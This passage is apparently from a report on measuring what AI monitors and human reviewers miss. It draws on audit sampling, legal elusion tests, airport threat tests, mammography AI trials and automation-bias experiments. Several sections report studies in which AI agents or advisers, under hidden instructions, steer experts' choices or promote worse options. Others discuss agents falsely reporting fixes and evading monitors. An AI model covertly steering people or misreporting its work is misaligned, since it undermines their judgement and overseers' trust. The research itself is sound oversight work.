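A team can spread the auditing over time. If it audits 300 items a day and finds nothing for 50 days, it has read 15,000 items and can conclude that the ranker missed no more than about 20 a day on average. This works only if the ranker and the material stay much the same for those 50 days, and the average could hide a single day with many misses.

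### Sampling more heavily below the cut-off

If the ranker is any good, outputs just below the cut-off are more likely to be bad than those at the bottom of the ranking, so an audit can sample that region more heavily. Suppose 16 of the 20 misses are among the 4,000 outputs just below the cut-off and the other four are scattered among the remaining 95,000. A team with time to audit 1,000 outputs could take 800 from the 4,000 and 200 from the rest.

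The 800 audits will find about three misses, with a 97% chance of finding at least one. Each miss found in the upper band counts as five in the estimate, because the team read a fifth of that band, and each miss found below that band counts as 475. A uniform sample of 1,000 would usually find no misses and give an estimate of zero. If it found one, the estimate would be 99.

However, the team learns very little about the lower 95,000. If a sample of 200 from that group contains no misses, the group could still contain as many as 1,425, whereas a uniform sample of 1,000 with no misses would have put the upper limit for the whole pile at 297. If the ranker fails to recognise some new kind of fault and all 20 misses are in the lower group, the 200 audits have only a 4% chance of finding one. Benchmarks suggest this is a realistic worry, because rankers' misses tend to cluster in particular languages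 and kinds of text. A team that samples near the cut-off therefore also needs a substantial random sample from the rest, and probably a separate one for any category where a miss would do serious harm.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have used audits of this kind for years. In a large American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other's requests, and there may be millions to search. In technology-assisted review, a model trained on lawyers' decisions ranks the documents, and the lawyers leave the lowest-ranked ones unread. The side handing over documents then draws a random sample of the unread ones and counts how many are relevant. This elusion test estimates the elusion rate, which is the share of unread documents that are relevant.

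When relevant items are rare, almost any discarded pile is nearly clean, so a low elusion rate is easily misread as success, and the number that matters is recall. In the AI example, the elusion rate is 20 ÷ 99,000, or 0.02%, although the ranker missed a fifth of the bad outputs. A ranker that picked its 1,000 outputs at random would still have an elusion rate of only 0.1%.

A federal court in Illinois adopted a more informative procedure in 2018 for a price-fixing case about chicken, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. An expert re-reads 500 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software excluded from review. The expert does not know which pile a document came from. Suppose the piles hold 40,000, 60,000 and 900,000 documents, and the expert finds these numbers of relevant ones:

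| Pile | Documents in pile | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 40,000 | 450 of 500 | 36,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 60,000 | 25 of 500 | 3,000 |
| Software excluded | 900,000 | 10 of 2,000 | 4,500 |

The review as a whole found 36,000 of 43,500 relevant documents, or 83%. The reviewers missed 3,000 and the software missed 4,500, so the lawyers know which stage to improve. The software's figure is quite uncertain, because ten relevant documents in a sample of 2,000 are compatible with anything from about 2,200 to 8,300 in the excluded pile. That uncertainty alone means the review's recall could be anywhere from 76% to 87%.

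Under the Illinois order, recall of around 70–80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the judgement also depends on what kind of documents the review missed. Courts can accept such a target partly because relevant documents often repeat one another, whereas a hidden fault in login code has no duplicate elsewhere among the outputs. Sample size is also a problem when the procedure is applied to AI outputs. An elusion sample of 2,000 works when one excluded document in 200 is relevant, but a sample of that size from the 99,000 discarded outputs would contain none of the 20 misses about two times in three.

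### When to stop screening papers

Researchers who write systematic reviews try to find every study on a question, and they may have to screen 10,000 abstracts to find 200 relevant ones. Screening software such as ASReview re-ranks the remaining abstracts as the researchers accept and reject them, so most of the relevant ones come up early. The researchers have no fixed number of abstracts to screen and have to decide when to stop.

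A common rule of thumb is to stop reading after a long run of irrelevant abstracts, say 100. Such a run shows that there are no more abstracts like those the researcher accepted. It is weaker evidence that there are no more relevant ones, because a relevant study with unusual vocabulary could be ranked near the bottom.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen proposed a statistical stopping rule in 2020. In its simplest form, the researcher stops following the ranking and reads randomly chosen abstracts from the remainder until the sample makes it unlikely that recall is below the target. Suppose she has screened 4,000 of 10,000 abstracts, found 190 relevant ones, and wants 95% recall, which means she can miss at most ten. To rule out 11 or more among the remaining 6,000 with 95% confidence, she needs a random sample of about 1,430 that contains no relevant abstracts. She would then have read 5,430 abstracts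 and saved 46% of the work. Reviewers often report "work saved over sampling", which here is 41%, because skipping 5% of the abstracts at random would also have given 95% recall on average.

Screening software can save much less work in practice than evaluations suggest. In tests on past reviews, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's stopping rule reliably reached its recall target but saved only 17% of the work on average, while earlier stopping rules gave inconsistent recall. Many evaluations report a larger saving, measured at the point where the ranker had found 95% of the relevant studies. The evaluators could identify that point because people had already screened everything. A researcher with a new topic can't, so a good part of the apparent saving is lost to the extra screening needed to check that enough studies have been found.

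Newer tools use large language models to screen papers and write the review. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, had 63 people, mostly students and researchers, try a tool that makes users approve the search, the choice of papers and the final report. After about 15 minutes, 35% reported high trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked further. Those who expected to save more time tended to trust the summaries more, though the link was modest. The survey measured attitudes, not missed papers. Still, someone content with an unchecked summary seems unlikely to read 1,430 more abstracts to confirm that the search is complete.

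### Planted threats at airports

In the example, a team using seeded items might plant 100 bad outputs. If the ranker and reviewers treat them like real ones, the ranker passes 80 to the reviewers, who catch 60. The end-to-end miss rate is 40%, with a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The team also sees that the ranker and the reviewers each missed 20. A random audit would need many thousands of readings to measure the ranker's misses with comparable precision.

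In this example, the seeds take up 80 of the 1,000 places in the queue and push out 80 real outputs. They also double the number of bad outputs that reviewers see, which may make the reviewers more alert than usual.

American airports run such tests continuously, using images of fictitious weapons from a library. If the screener presses a button to report the weapon, the system logs a hit and displays a message that it was a test. If the screener lets the bag through, the system logs a miss. Over months, these records give a detection rate for each screener and each type of weapon, but they cover only the person at the X-ray screen.

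Covert tests cover more of the checkpoint because testers try to carry real objects through it. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who searched him missed the fake bomb taped to his back. These results put the miss rate for attempts of this kind between about 88% and 99%. The testers knew the system's weak points, so ordinary passengers who forget a knife in a bag are presumably caught more often. The figure is more relevant to deliberate attackers, who would also look for weak points.

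Testing software that ranks bags would require the same choice of which weapons to plant. Crude weapons test how well a checkpoint catches careless people and well-hidden ones test how well it catches skilled people, so neither test gives an overall miss rate.

### MASAI: one reader or two

Medicine offers the best examples of tracking outcomes, because a missed cancer usually grows until someone finds it. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, a breast X-ray. Screening programmes can count interval cancers, which are those found after a clear result but before the next screening round.

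*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a randomised trial at four sites in southern Sweden that tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader. Transpara, a commercial AI system, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1–9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or more, but radiologists were instructed to look at the image before switching the marks on. For roughly the top 1% of mammograms by risk, they were instructed to call the woman back for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

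Radiologists could see the score as they read, and the researchers hoped that a high score would make them more careful and a low score would make them less likely to call healthy women back. This deliberate use of automation bias could make a cancer with a low score easier to miss, because only one radiologist reads the scan instead of two, and that radiologist has already seen the low score. Still, the radiologists did not follow the software blindly, and they called back only 39% of the women in the top-risk group.

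Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read. The interval cancer data come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, and the raw counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

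| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers as a share of known cancers | 19.5% | 26.2% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Another 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never spread. About half of these were high-grade and so more likely to become invasive.

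The trial mainly tested whether fewer readings would lead to more missed cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The upper end of the interval is an 18% increase, so the method narrowly passed.

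ecancer's report, based on material from *The Lancet*, presents the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That is the best single estimate, but it rests on a difference of 11 cancers, and chance could easily produce one that large. The trial gives good evidence that halving the reading did not do much harm. It gives only weak evidence that AI prevented interval cancers.

### How well interval cancers measure misses

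Some tumours are invisible at screening or start growing afterwards, so not every interval cancer is a miss. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-read the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the safety analysis of MASAI, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a similar range of 20–30% for highly suspicious signs.

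Randomisation deals with most of this problem, since tumours that nobody could have seen should be about equally common in both groups. But these tumours also make it harder to detect a difference between the groups. If 30% of the 93 interval cancers in the control group were visible, perfect reading would have prevented only 28 of them. The result of a trial with more than 100,000 women therefore depends on a change in a few dozen cases.

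Some misses also don't become interval cancers within two years. The groups were almost equal in size, so they should have started with about the same number of cancers, but doctors know of 420 in the AI group and only 355 in the control group. Some of the 65 missing cancers may still be growing unnoticed in the control group, and others may be of a kind that would never have caused symptoms. If the control group had 420 detectable cancers, double reading found 62% of them, not the 74% that Gommers and colleagues report. The 19.5% in the table is probably too low for the same reason. The next screening round should find many of the slow-growing tumours, and Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says the team plans to study that round, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

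A longer follow-up brings more late cancers into the count, which changes the measured detection rate a good deal. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 British mammograms and counted cancers over 39 months. The first radiologist to read each image had detected 43.7% of those cancers, and the AI system detected 54.1%. These figures aren't directly comparable with MASAI's because they describe a single reader.

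The published MASAI results don't separate the software's mistakes from the radiologists'. An interval cancer with a score of 3 suggests that triage failed, but if the score was 10, two radiologists missed the cancer despite knowing the risk was high. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study of the same software, gives some idea of the proportions. With the version used in MASAI, 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening scored 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. MASAI's rule would have sent more than half of the interval cancers to a single reader.

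A newer version of the software gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but the share for interval cancers stayed at 44.5%. Because of verification bias, a developer who tested the software only on cancers that radiologists had found would have seen a clear improvement, even though the new version was no better at giving a top score to the cancers they had missed.

MASAI also tested two uses of AI together. The AI reduced the number of readings and gave radiologists scores and marks that may have helped them see more, and this help may account for most of the gain in detection. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis covering more than a million examinations, found that cancer detection with AI was practically the same as with conventional double reading (a ratio of 1.01). The designs that used AI for triage cut initial readings by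 44–70%, and MASAI's gain in detection was an outlier among them. A team that copies only the triage can therefore expect to save time but may not find more.

### PRAIM: reading what the software cleared

PRAIM, a German study at 12 sites, comes closer to the case where software discards items altogether. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women. A total of 119 radiologists read their mammograms between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal. Its "safety net" raised an alert when a radiologist passed an examination that the software considered highly suspicious. Two radiologists still read each examination, including those tagged normal.

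Because two radiologists also read each examination that the software tagged normal, the study could count cancers that the software had missed. Radiologists found 2,881 cancers in total, 45 of them among the 262,055 examinations tagged normal, which gives a ranker miss rate of 1.6%. The true rate is higher, since both radiologists will have overlooked some of the cancers that the software missed.

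The tag may have made radiologists overlook cancers. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 normal-tagged examinations when at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. In the control group, where neither used it, they found 25 among 107,164, and at that rate the AI group would have had about 36. The difference could be chance because the numbers are small, and examinations were not randomly assigned to the groups. But radiologists did spend less time on normal-tagged images, with a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for images without a tag. An audit is likely to undercount the software's misses if reviewers can see which items it has cleared.

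In the AI group, the safety net showed radiologists 2,233 alerts about exams they had read as normal. They changed their minds on 1,077, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 204 of these women. Eisemann and colleagues believe these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those were cancers.

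Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, readings would have fallen by 56.7%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% in the study itself. On these figures, the safety net found about ten times as many cancers as skipping those readings would have missed.

This comparison is less reliable than MASAI's because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the normal-tagged images quickly, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. This left the control group with a larger share of the cancers, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis and reweight the data. The adjusted results held up in several checks. The published results don't include interval cancers, which would show what both the software and the radiologists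 missed, because counting them required another two or three years of follow-up.

### A second look at cleared mammograms

Some studies check cleared cases directly instead of waiting for missed ones to surface. In GEMINI, a British study published as *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, radiologists first read the mammograms of 10,889 women in the routine way and found 106 cancers. An extra review of the women flagged only by the AI system found 11 more, so routine reading had missed at least 9% of the cancers.

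GEMINI also showed that items can be missed because they never reach the ranker. A coding error kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, from reaching the AI system, and the system's own rules excluded another 1,260 examinations. Radiologists still read every image, so none of these went unread. If people saw only what the ranker sent them, items without a score would go unread, and an audit that sampled from the ranked list would not find them.

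ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial, resembles an audit of cases just below the cut-off. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how the trial invited women whose mammogram was clear but whose AI score was in the top 6.9%. It randomly assigned them to an MRI scan, which can show tumours that a mammogram does not, or to no scan. Hall's *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (December 2026) reported that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower in the group with scans. So a good many of the cleared women with high scores had cancers that a better test could find early. The trial provides no evidence about the women with lower scores, who are the great majority.

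### What made these counts possible

All of these trials depended on a reliable way to settle each case. A biopsy shows whether a woman has cancer, and in Sweden a regional registry records the diagnosis even if she never returns to the screening centre. The MASAI researchers could link each cancer diagnosed later to a mammogram and to the woman's trial group. But a fault in an AI system's output may never be noticed, and even if someone notices it, they may not trace it back to that output.

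At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial tested the safety of removing a second reading but not the only reading. PRAIM's estimate of what would happen if some examinations went unread also relied on radiologists having read those examinations.

The researchers also needed time and many participants. Lång and colleagues calculated that they would need 100,000 women for an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase in interval cancers. An interim check after about 80,000 women confirmed that detection in the AI group was well above the minimum they had set for safety. England began a trial in November 2026 that is set to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

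The MASAI trial finished screening in December 2022, and its interval cancer results came out in January 2026, by which time a newer version of the software was available. PRAIM's supplier updated its models three times during the study. When the Google system went from old images to live use at 12 British sites, the mix of cases had shifted enough that the researchers had to reset its threshold. A miss rate that takes three years to measure applies to the ranker as it was three years earlier, so a team whose ranker changes every few months would need seeded items and random audits to cover the time in between.

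## Experiments on reviewers who work with machine flags

The mammography trials counted the cancers that screening missed, but they could rarely show how much a score had influenced the radiologist who overlooked one. Experiments can show this because the researchers decide in advance which flags will be wrong, then compare how well people do with and without the flags.

### Problems the machine did not mention

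A reviewer makes a commission error when she follows wrong advice from the machine, and she can avoid it by checking what the machine has flagged. To avoid an omission error, she has to keep searching the unflagged material, which is most of the total and mostly sound.

Ranking encourages omission errors because a low rank looks like clearance. An output ranked 950th out of 100,000 is still in the top 1%, but a reviewer who reaches it late in the day may skim it because of its position. Unmarked passages in a highly ranked output can also look cleared. Reviewers also treat other signals as clearance. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

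Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for an experiment of this design. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for events that required a button press. For half of the students, an aid announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

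| What the aid did | Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the instruments missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six. Skitka and colleagues wrote in 1999 that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but in the NASA figures this is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed.

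On these figures, the aid raised accuracy by 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 52 when it was wrong, so it would reduce accuracy overall if it failed on more than about a fifth of events. This calculation treats all events as equally important, but the faults a monitor misses may be the most harmful ones, particularly if someone has hidden them. The aid could then do more harm than good at a much lower failure rate.

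The students underestimated the aid. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Knowing in general that the aid made mistakes was evidently not enough to make them check. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds, but a correlation among 39 people can't establish that the feeling caused the errors.

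Professionals make omission errors too. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) had 20 British mammogram readers judge 60 cases, half of them with cancer, while a computer marked suspicious areas. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without the marks. The researchers chose cases so that the computer's marks were wrong for an unusually large share of the cancers. Readers who used the computer detected 21% of the cancers it left unmarked, while readers without it detected 46%. These cancers were difficult, since even the unaided readers missed more than half. The two groups were also different people, so some of the gap may reflect differences in skill.

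In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), 120 medical students near the end of their degrees prescribed medicines for simulated patients. Compared with having no alerts, correct alerts in simple cases reduced the share of prescribing errors that students overlooked by 38 percentage points, and incorrect alerts raised it by 33 points. Students who usually get alerts may assume that a prescription is safe when none appears, whereas students without alerts know they must check the dose themselves. When the system raised a false alarm in a simple case, students acted on it 66% of the time.

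### Wrong ratings and experienced readers

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists were given suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The figures below come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

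| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were 37 percentage points less accurate when the system's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy, but right ones probably also raised it above what they would have achieved alone. A wrong rating may be only one step off on the scale, so it is not necessarily a missed cancer. Still, the system was wrong 30% of the time, which gave the radiologists plenty of opportunity to notice that it was unreliable. They would have much less opportunity with a real system that was wrong 3% of the time.

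*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a small study of brain scans, found that false AI marks lowered accuracy among less experienced readers but not among the most experienced. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 scans. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. With 30 readings per group, the AI could still have had a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

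Both studies tested what people do with wrong advice. Experience may help less when the machine gives no warning. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots in simulated flights and found that the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Long experience with reliable equipment may teach people that the absence of a warning usually means nothing is wrong.

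Aids can still be well worth having. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which AI raised 40 clinicians' accuracy at finding torn ligaments on knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Per 100 scans, the clinicians made about nine fewer mistakes with the AI, and automation bias accounted for just under two of the mistakes they still made.

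### Rare problems

People miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, because someone who almost never finds anything learns to stop searching sooner. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among overlapping objects in images that resembled baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

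Bad AI outputs may be even rarer. In the running example, one output in 1,000 is bad, so reviewers who read randomly chosen outputs would probably do worse than Wolfe's subjects did at the lowest rate Wolfe tested. Ranking raises the rate to 8% in the queue they review. If the prevalence effect carries over from images to text and code, ranking should reduce the share of bad outputs that reviewers read but miss, as well as save them time.

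In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists read 758 old Swedish screening mammograms in pairs, without AI. Half the mammograms came from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years, but the radiologists did not know the proportion. At least six weeks later, they read the mammograms again with a commercial AI system that scored each mammogram and marked suspicious spots.

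| Setting | Cancers detected | Healthy women called back |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, where cancer was rare | 232 of 379 (61%) | 6 of 379 |
| Half the list has cancer, no AI | 307 of 379 (81%) | 124 of 379 |
| Half the list has cancer, with AI | 284 of 379 (75%) | 53 of 379 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and lowered their threshold for suspicion. They called back 75 more women with cancer than the original readers had, but also 118 more healthy women, so they had become more inclined to suspect cancer in general. The comparison is imperfect because the original readers were different people, who could consult earlier images and whose decisions had consequences for patients.

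Reviewers working from a ranked queue should therefore miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms. In AI companies, the false alarms would be sound outputs that reviewers reject or send back, and any estimate of a review's value should include the harm this causes.

The AI moved the radiologists' judgements back towards those of ordinary screening, because its supplier's threshold had been matched to ordinary conditions in an earlier study. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had detected without it and detected 16 that they had missed without it. They also made fewer than half as many false alarms and read faster, averaging 13 seconds per examination instead of 21. When the AI's score was low, they often dropped their own suspicions. This happened 168 times across the two reading positions, and in 57 of these cases the woman had cancer. The radiologists were most likely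 to drop suspicions based on subtle signs, and they rarely changed their minds about findings they had rated as probably cancer.

Prevalence also affects random audits. In the running example, only about one in 5,000 of the 99,000 discarded outputs is bad, and people miss the largest share of bad items when they are this rare. If the auditor missed the usual 25%, the estimated number of ranker misses would average 15 instead of the true 20. If she missed 50%, it would average 10. Mixing audit items into the ordinary queue avoids most of the problem. With 300 audit items added to the 1,000 ranked ones, about 6% of what the reviewer reads is bad.

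The order of the queue matters for the same reason. Suppose the first 100 outputs contain 40 bad ones and the last 500 contain five. A reviewer who works from the top sees the share of bad outputs fall from 40% to 1% during the day, and by the end she has good reason to expect none. Shuffling the whole queue would keep the rate steady, but if she ran out of time, some of the highest-scoring outputs would go unread. It is safer to shuffle within blocks small enough to finish.

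### Advice from language models

The aids in these experiments mostly gave a mark, a category or an instruction, but a language model can also give reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured wording makes automation bias more likely, though the studies it covers did not test this directly.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, published as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, and the others scored 85%. If the whole difference came from the three cases with wrong advice, the doctors who received it scored about 23 percentage points lower on those cases.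 All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which clearly did not make them immune to errors in its advice.

The closest evidence on judging claims comes from crowdworkers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 people decide whether claims were true. Those who read a language model's explanation were faster than those who read search results and about as accurate, but they tended to believe the explanation even when it was wrong. Professional fact-checkers would probably do better because they know where to look for official sources, though deadlines may limit how much they can check.

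Judgement calls with no single right answer are harder to study. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 analysts a realistic task with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The analysts had to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending it. The task included four analytical decisions. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) describes one of them, which was whether to give every farm equal weight or concentrate on the larger ones. For each decision, a coin flip selected one of two defensible options, and the researchers gave the agent hidden instructions to argue for it honestly.

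The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. When the agent disagreed with a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

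Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent made no error, and the 86% is not a reviewer miss rate. Going along with a competent colleague on a close question is often sensible. The analysts knew the statistical method but were new to farming, and the agent was told to take sides. Real agents may be less one-sided, but according to KIberblick, the agent settled on the same options in 91% of runs without any instructions, so they do have preferences. If thousands of analysts use the same agent, their choices will tend to lean the same way, and a second reviewer who also consults it adds little independent checking.

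The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's preference on that question shifted recommendations by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips together predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the study as a test of whether experts make the decisions that matter when they hand work to an agent, and the experts mostly did not make the four analytical decisions themselves.

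Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None of them suspected the coin flips. Similarly, when the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' simulator described their decisions, they were likely to falsely remember instrument readings that had not been there. A reviewer's written justification is therefore weak evidence that she reached the conclusion herself, and a company that audits its reviewers by reading their notes could be reading the monitor's reasoning instead of theirs.

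People also follow AI advice towards plainly worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 79–87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Asking reviewers whether they found a monitor useful would therefore probably not reveal that it had been compromised in this way.

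### When people overrode a wrong score

The best-known evidence that people can resist a faulty score comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. After the tool's launch, a technical fault corrupted some of its inputs, so screeners sometimes saw a miscalculated score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was miscalculated, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

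The screeners probably managed this because they had evidence that did not depend on the score. They knew what the caller had alleged, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records. If those records showed several earlier investigations but the score was low, they had reason to doubt the score.

Independent evidence can't be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students also had accurate instruments and still followed most of the wrong instructions. But the students were busy with a joystick, and they could respond to the aid without reading a gauge. A call screener has to learn about the case to do the job. She also deals with one family at a time and discusses difficult cases with a supervisor. The county had also screened calls for years without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues observed an accident instead of running an experiment, so nobody knows how much each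 condition contributed. Screeners also followed many of the wrong scores.

Laboratory subjects show some of the same discernment. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people chose between manoeuvres with advice from an automated aid. They followed the advice 75% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, so they noticed some of the errors but still accepted most of the bad advice.

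Reviewers of AI outputs are often in a worse position than the call screeners. If an agent reports that it has fixed a fault and the monitor rates the report as low risk, a reviewer who sees only the report and the score has nothing to check them against. She could catch a false report if she had the original files and a way to run the program herself. Providing these takes more work than displaying a score, and she also needs more time to use them.

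### Judging before seeing the score

Most analysts in the Anthropic study heard the agent's view before forming their own. One possible remedy is to have reviewers decide first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, some of whom had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's. Those who recorded a finding first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also rated its advice as less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording a finding first did not make the task take longer.

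Deciding first thus makes people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. This is worthwhile when the monitor's mistakes are serious and reviewers are competent without it. If reviewers are much weaker than the monitor, deciding first could raise the reviewer miss rate. Even after deciding first, the analysts switched sides in 60% of cases, so the advice still influenced them.

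In a ranked queue, a reviewer can form a view before she sees the score, but she already knows that the ranker selected the item. Hiding the exact score and the marked passages until she has finished her first reading removes most of the information in the ranker's output, and mixing in random items makes her less sure that the ranker selected the one she is reading.

Cognitive forcing features make people think before they can accept a machine's advice. An interface can have them decide first, make them wait, or show the advice only on request. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested these designs on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the AI's explanation, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance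 most.

A mandatory approval step is a much weaker measure. Islam and colleagues built such steps into their review tool, yet many users still trusted unchecked summaries. Someone can click "approve" without reading. Mitchell and colleagues describe how people stop paying attention to what they approve after repeated requests from an agent, and recommend adding friction only at important decisions. Being selective also saves time, since one extra minute per item would add almost 17 hours to 1,000 reviews.

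### Explanations

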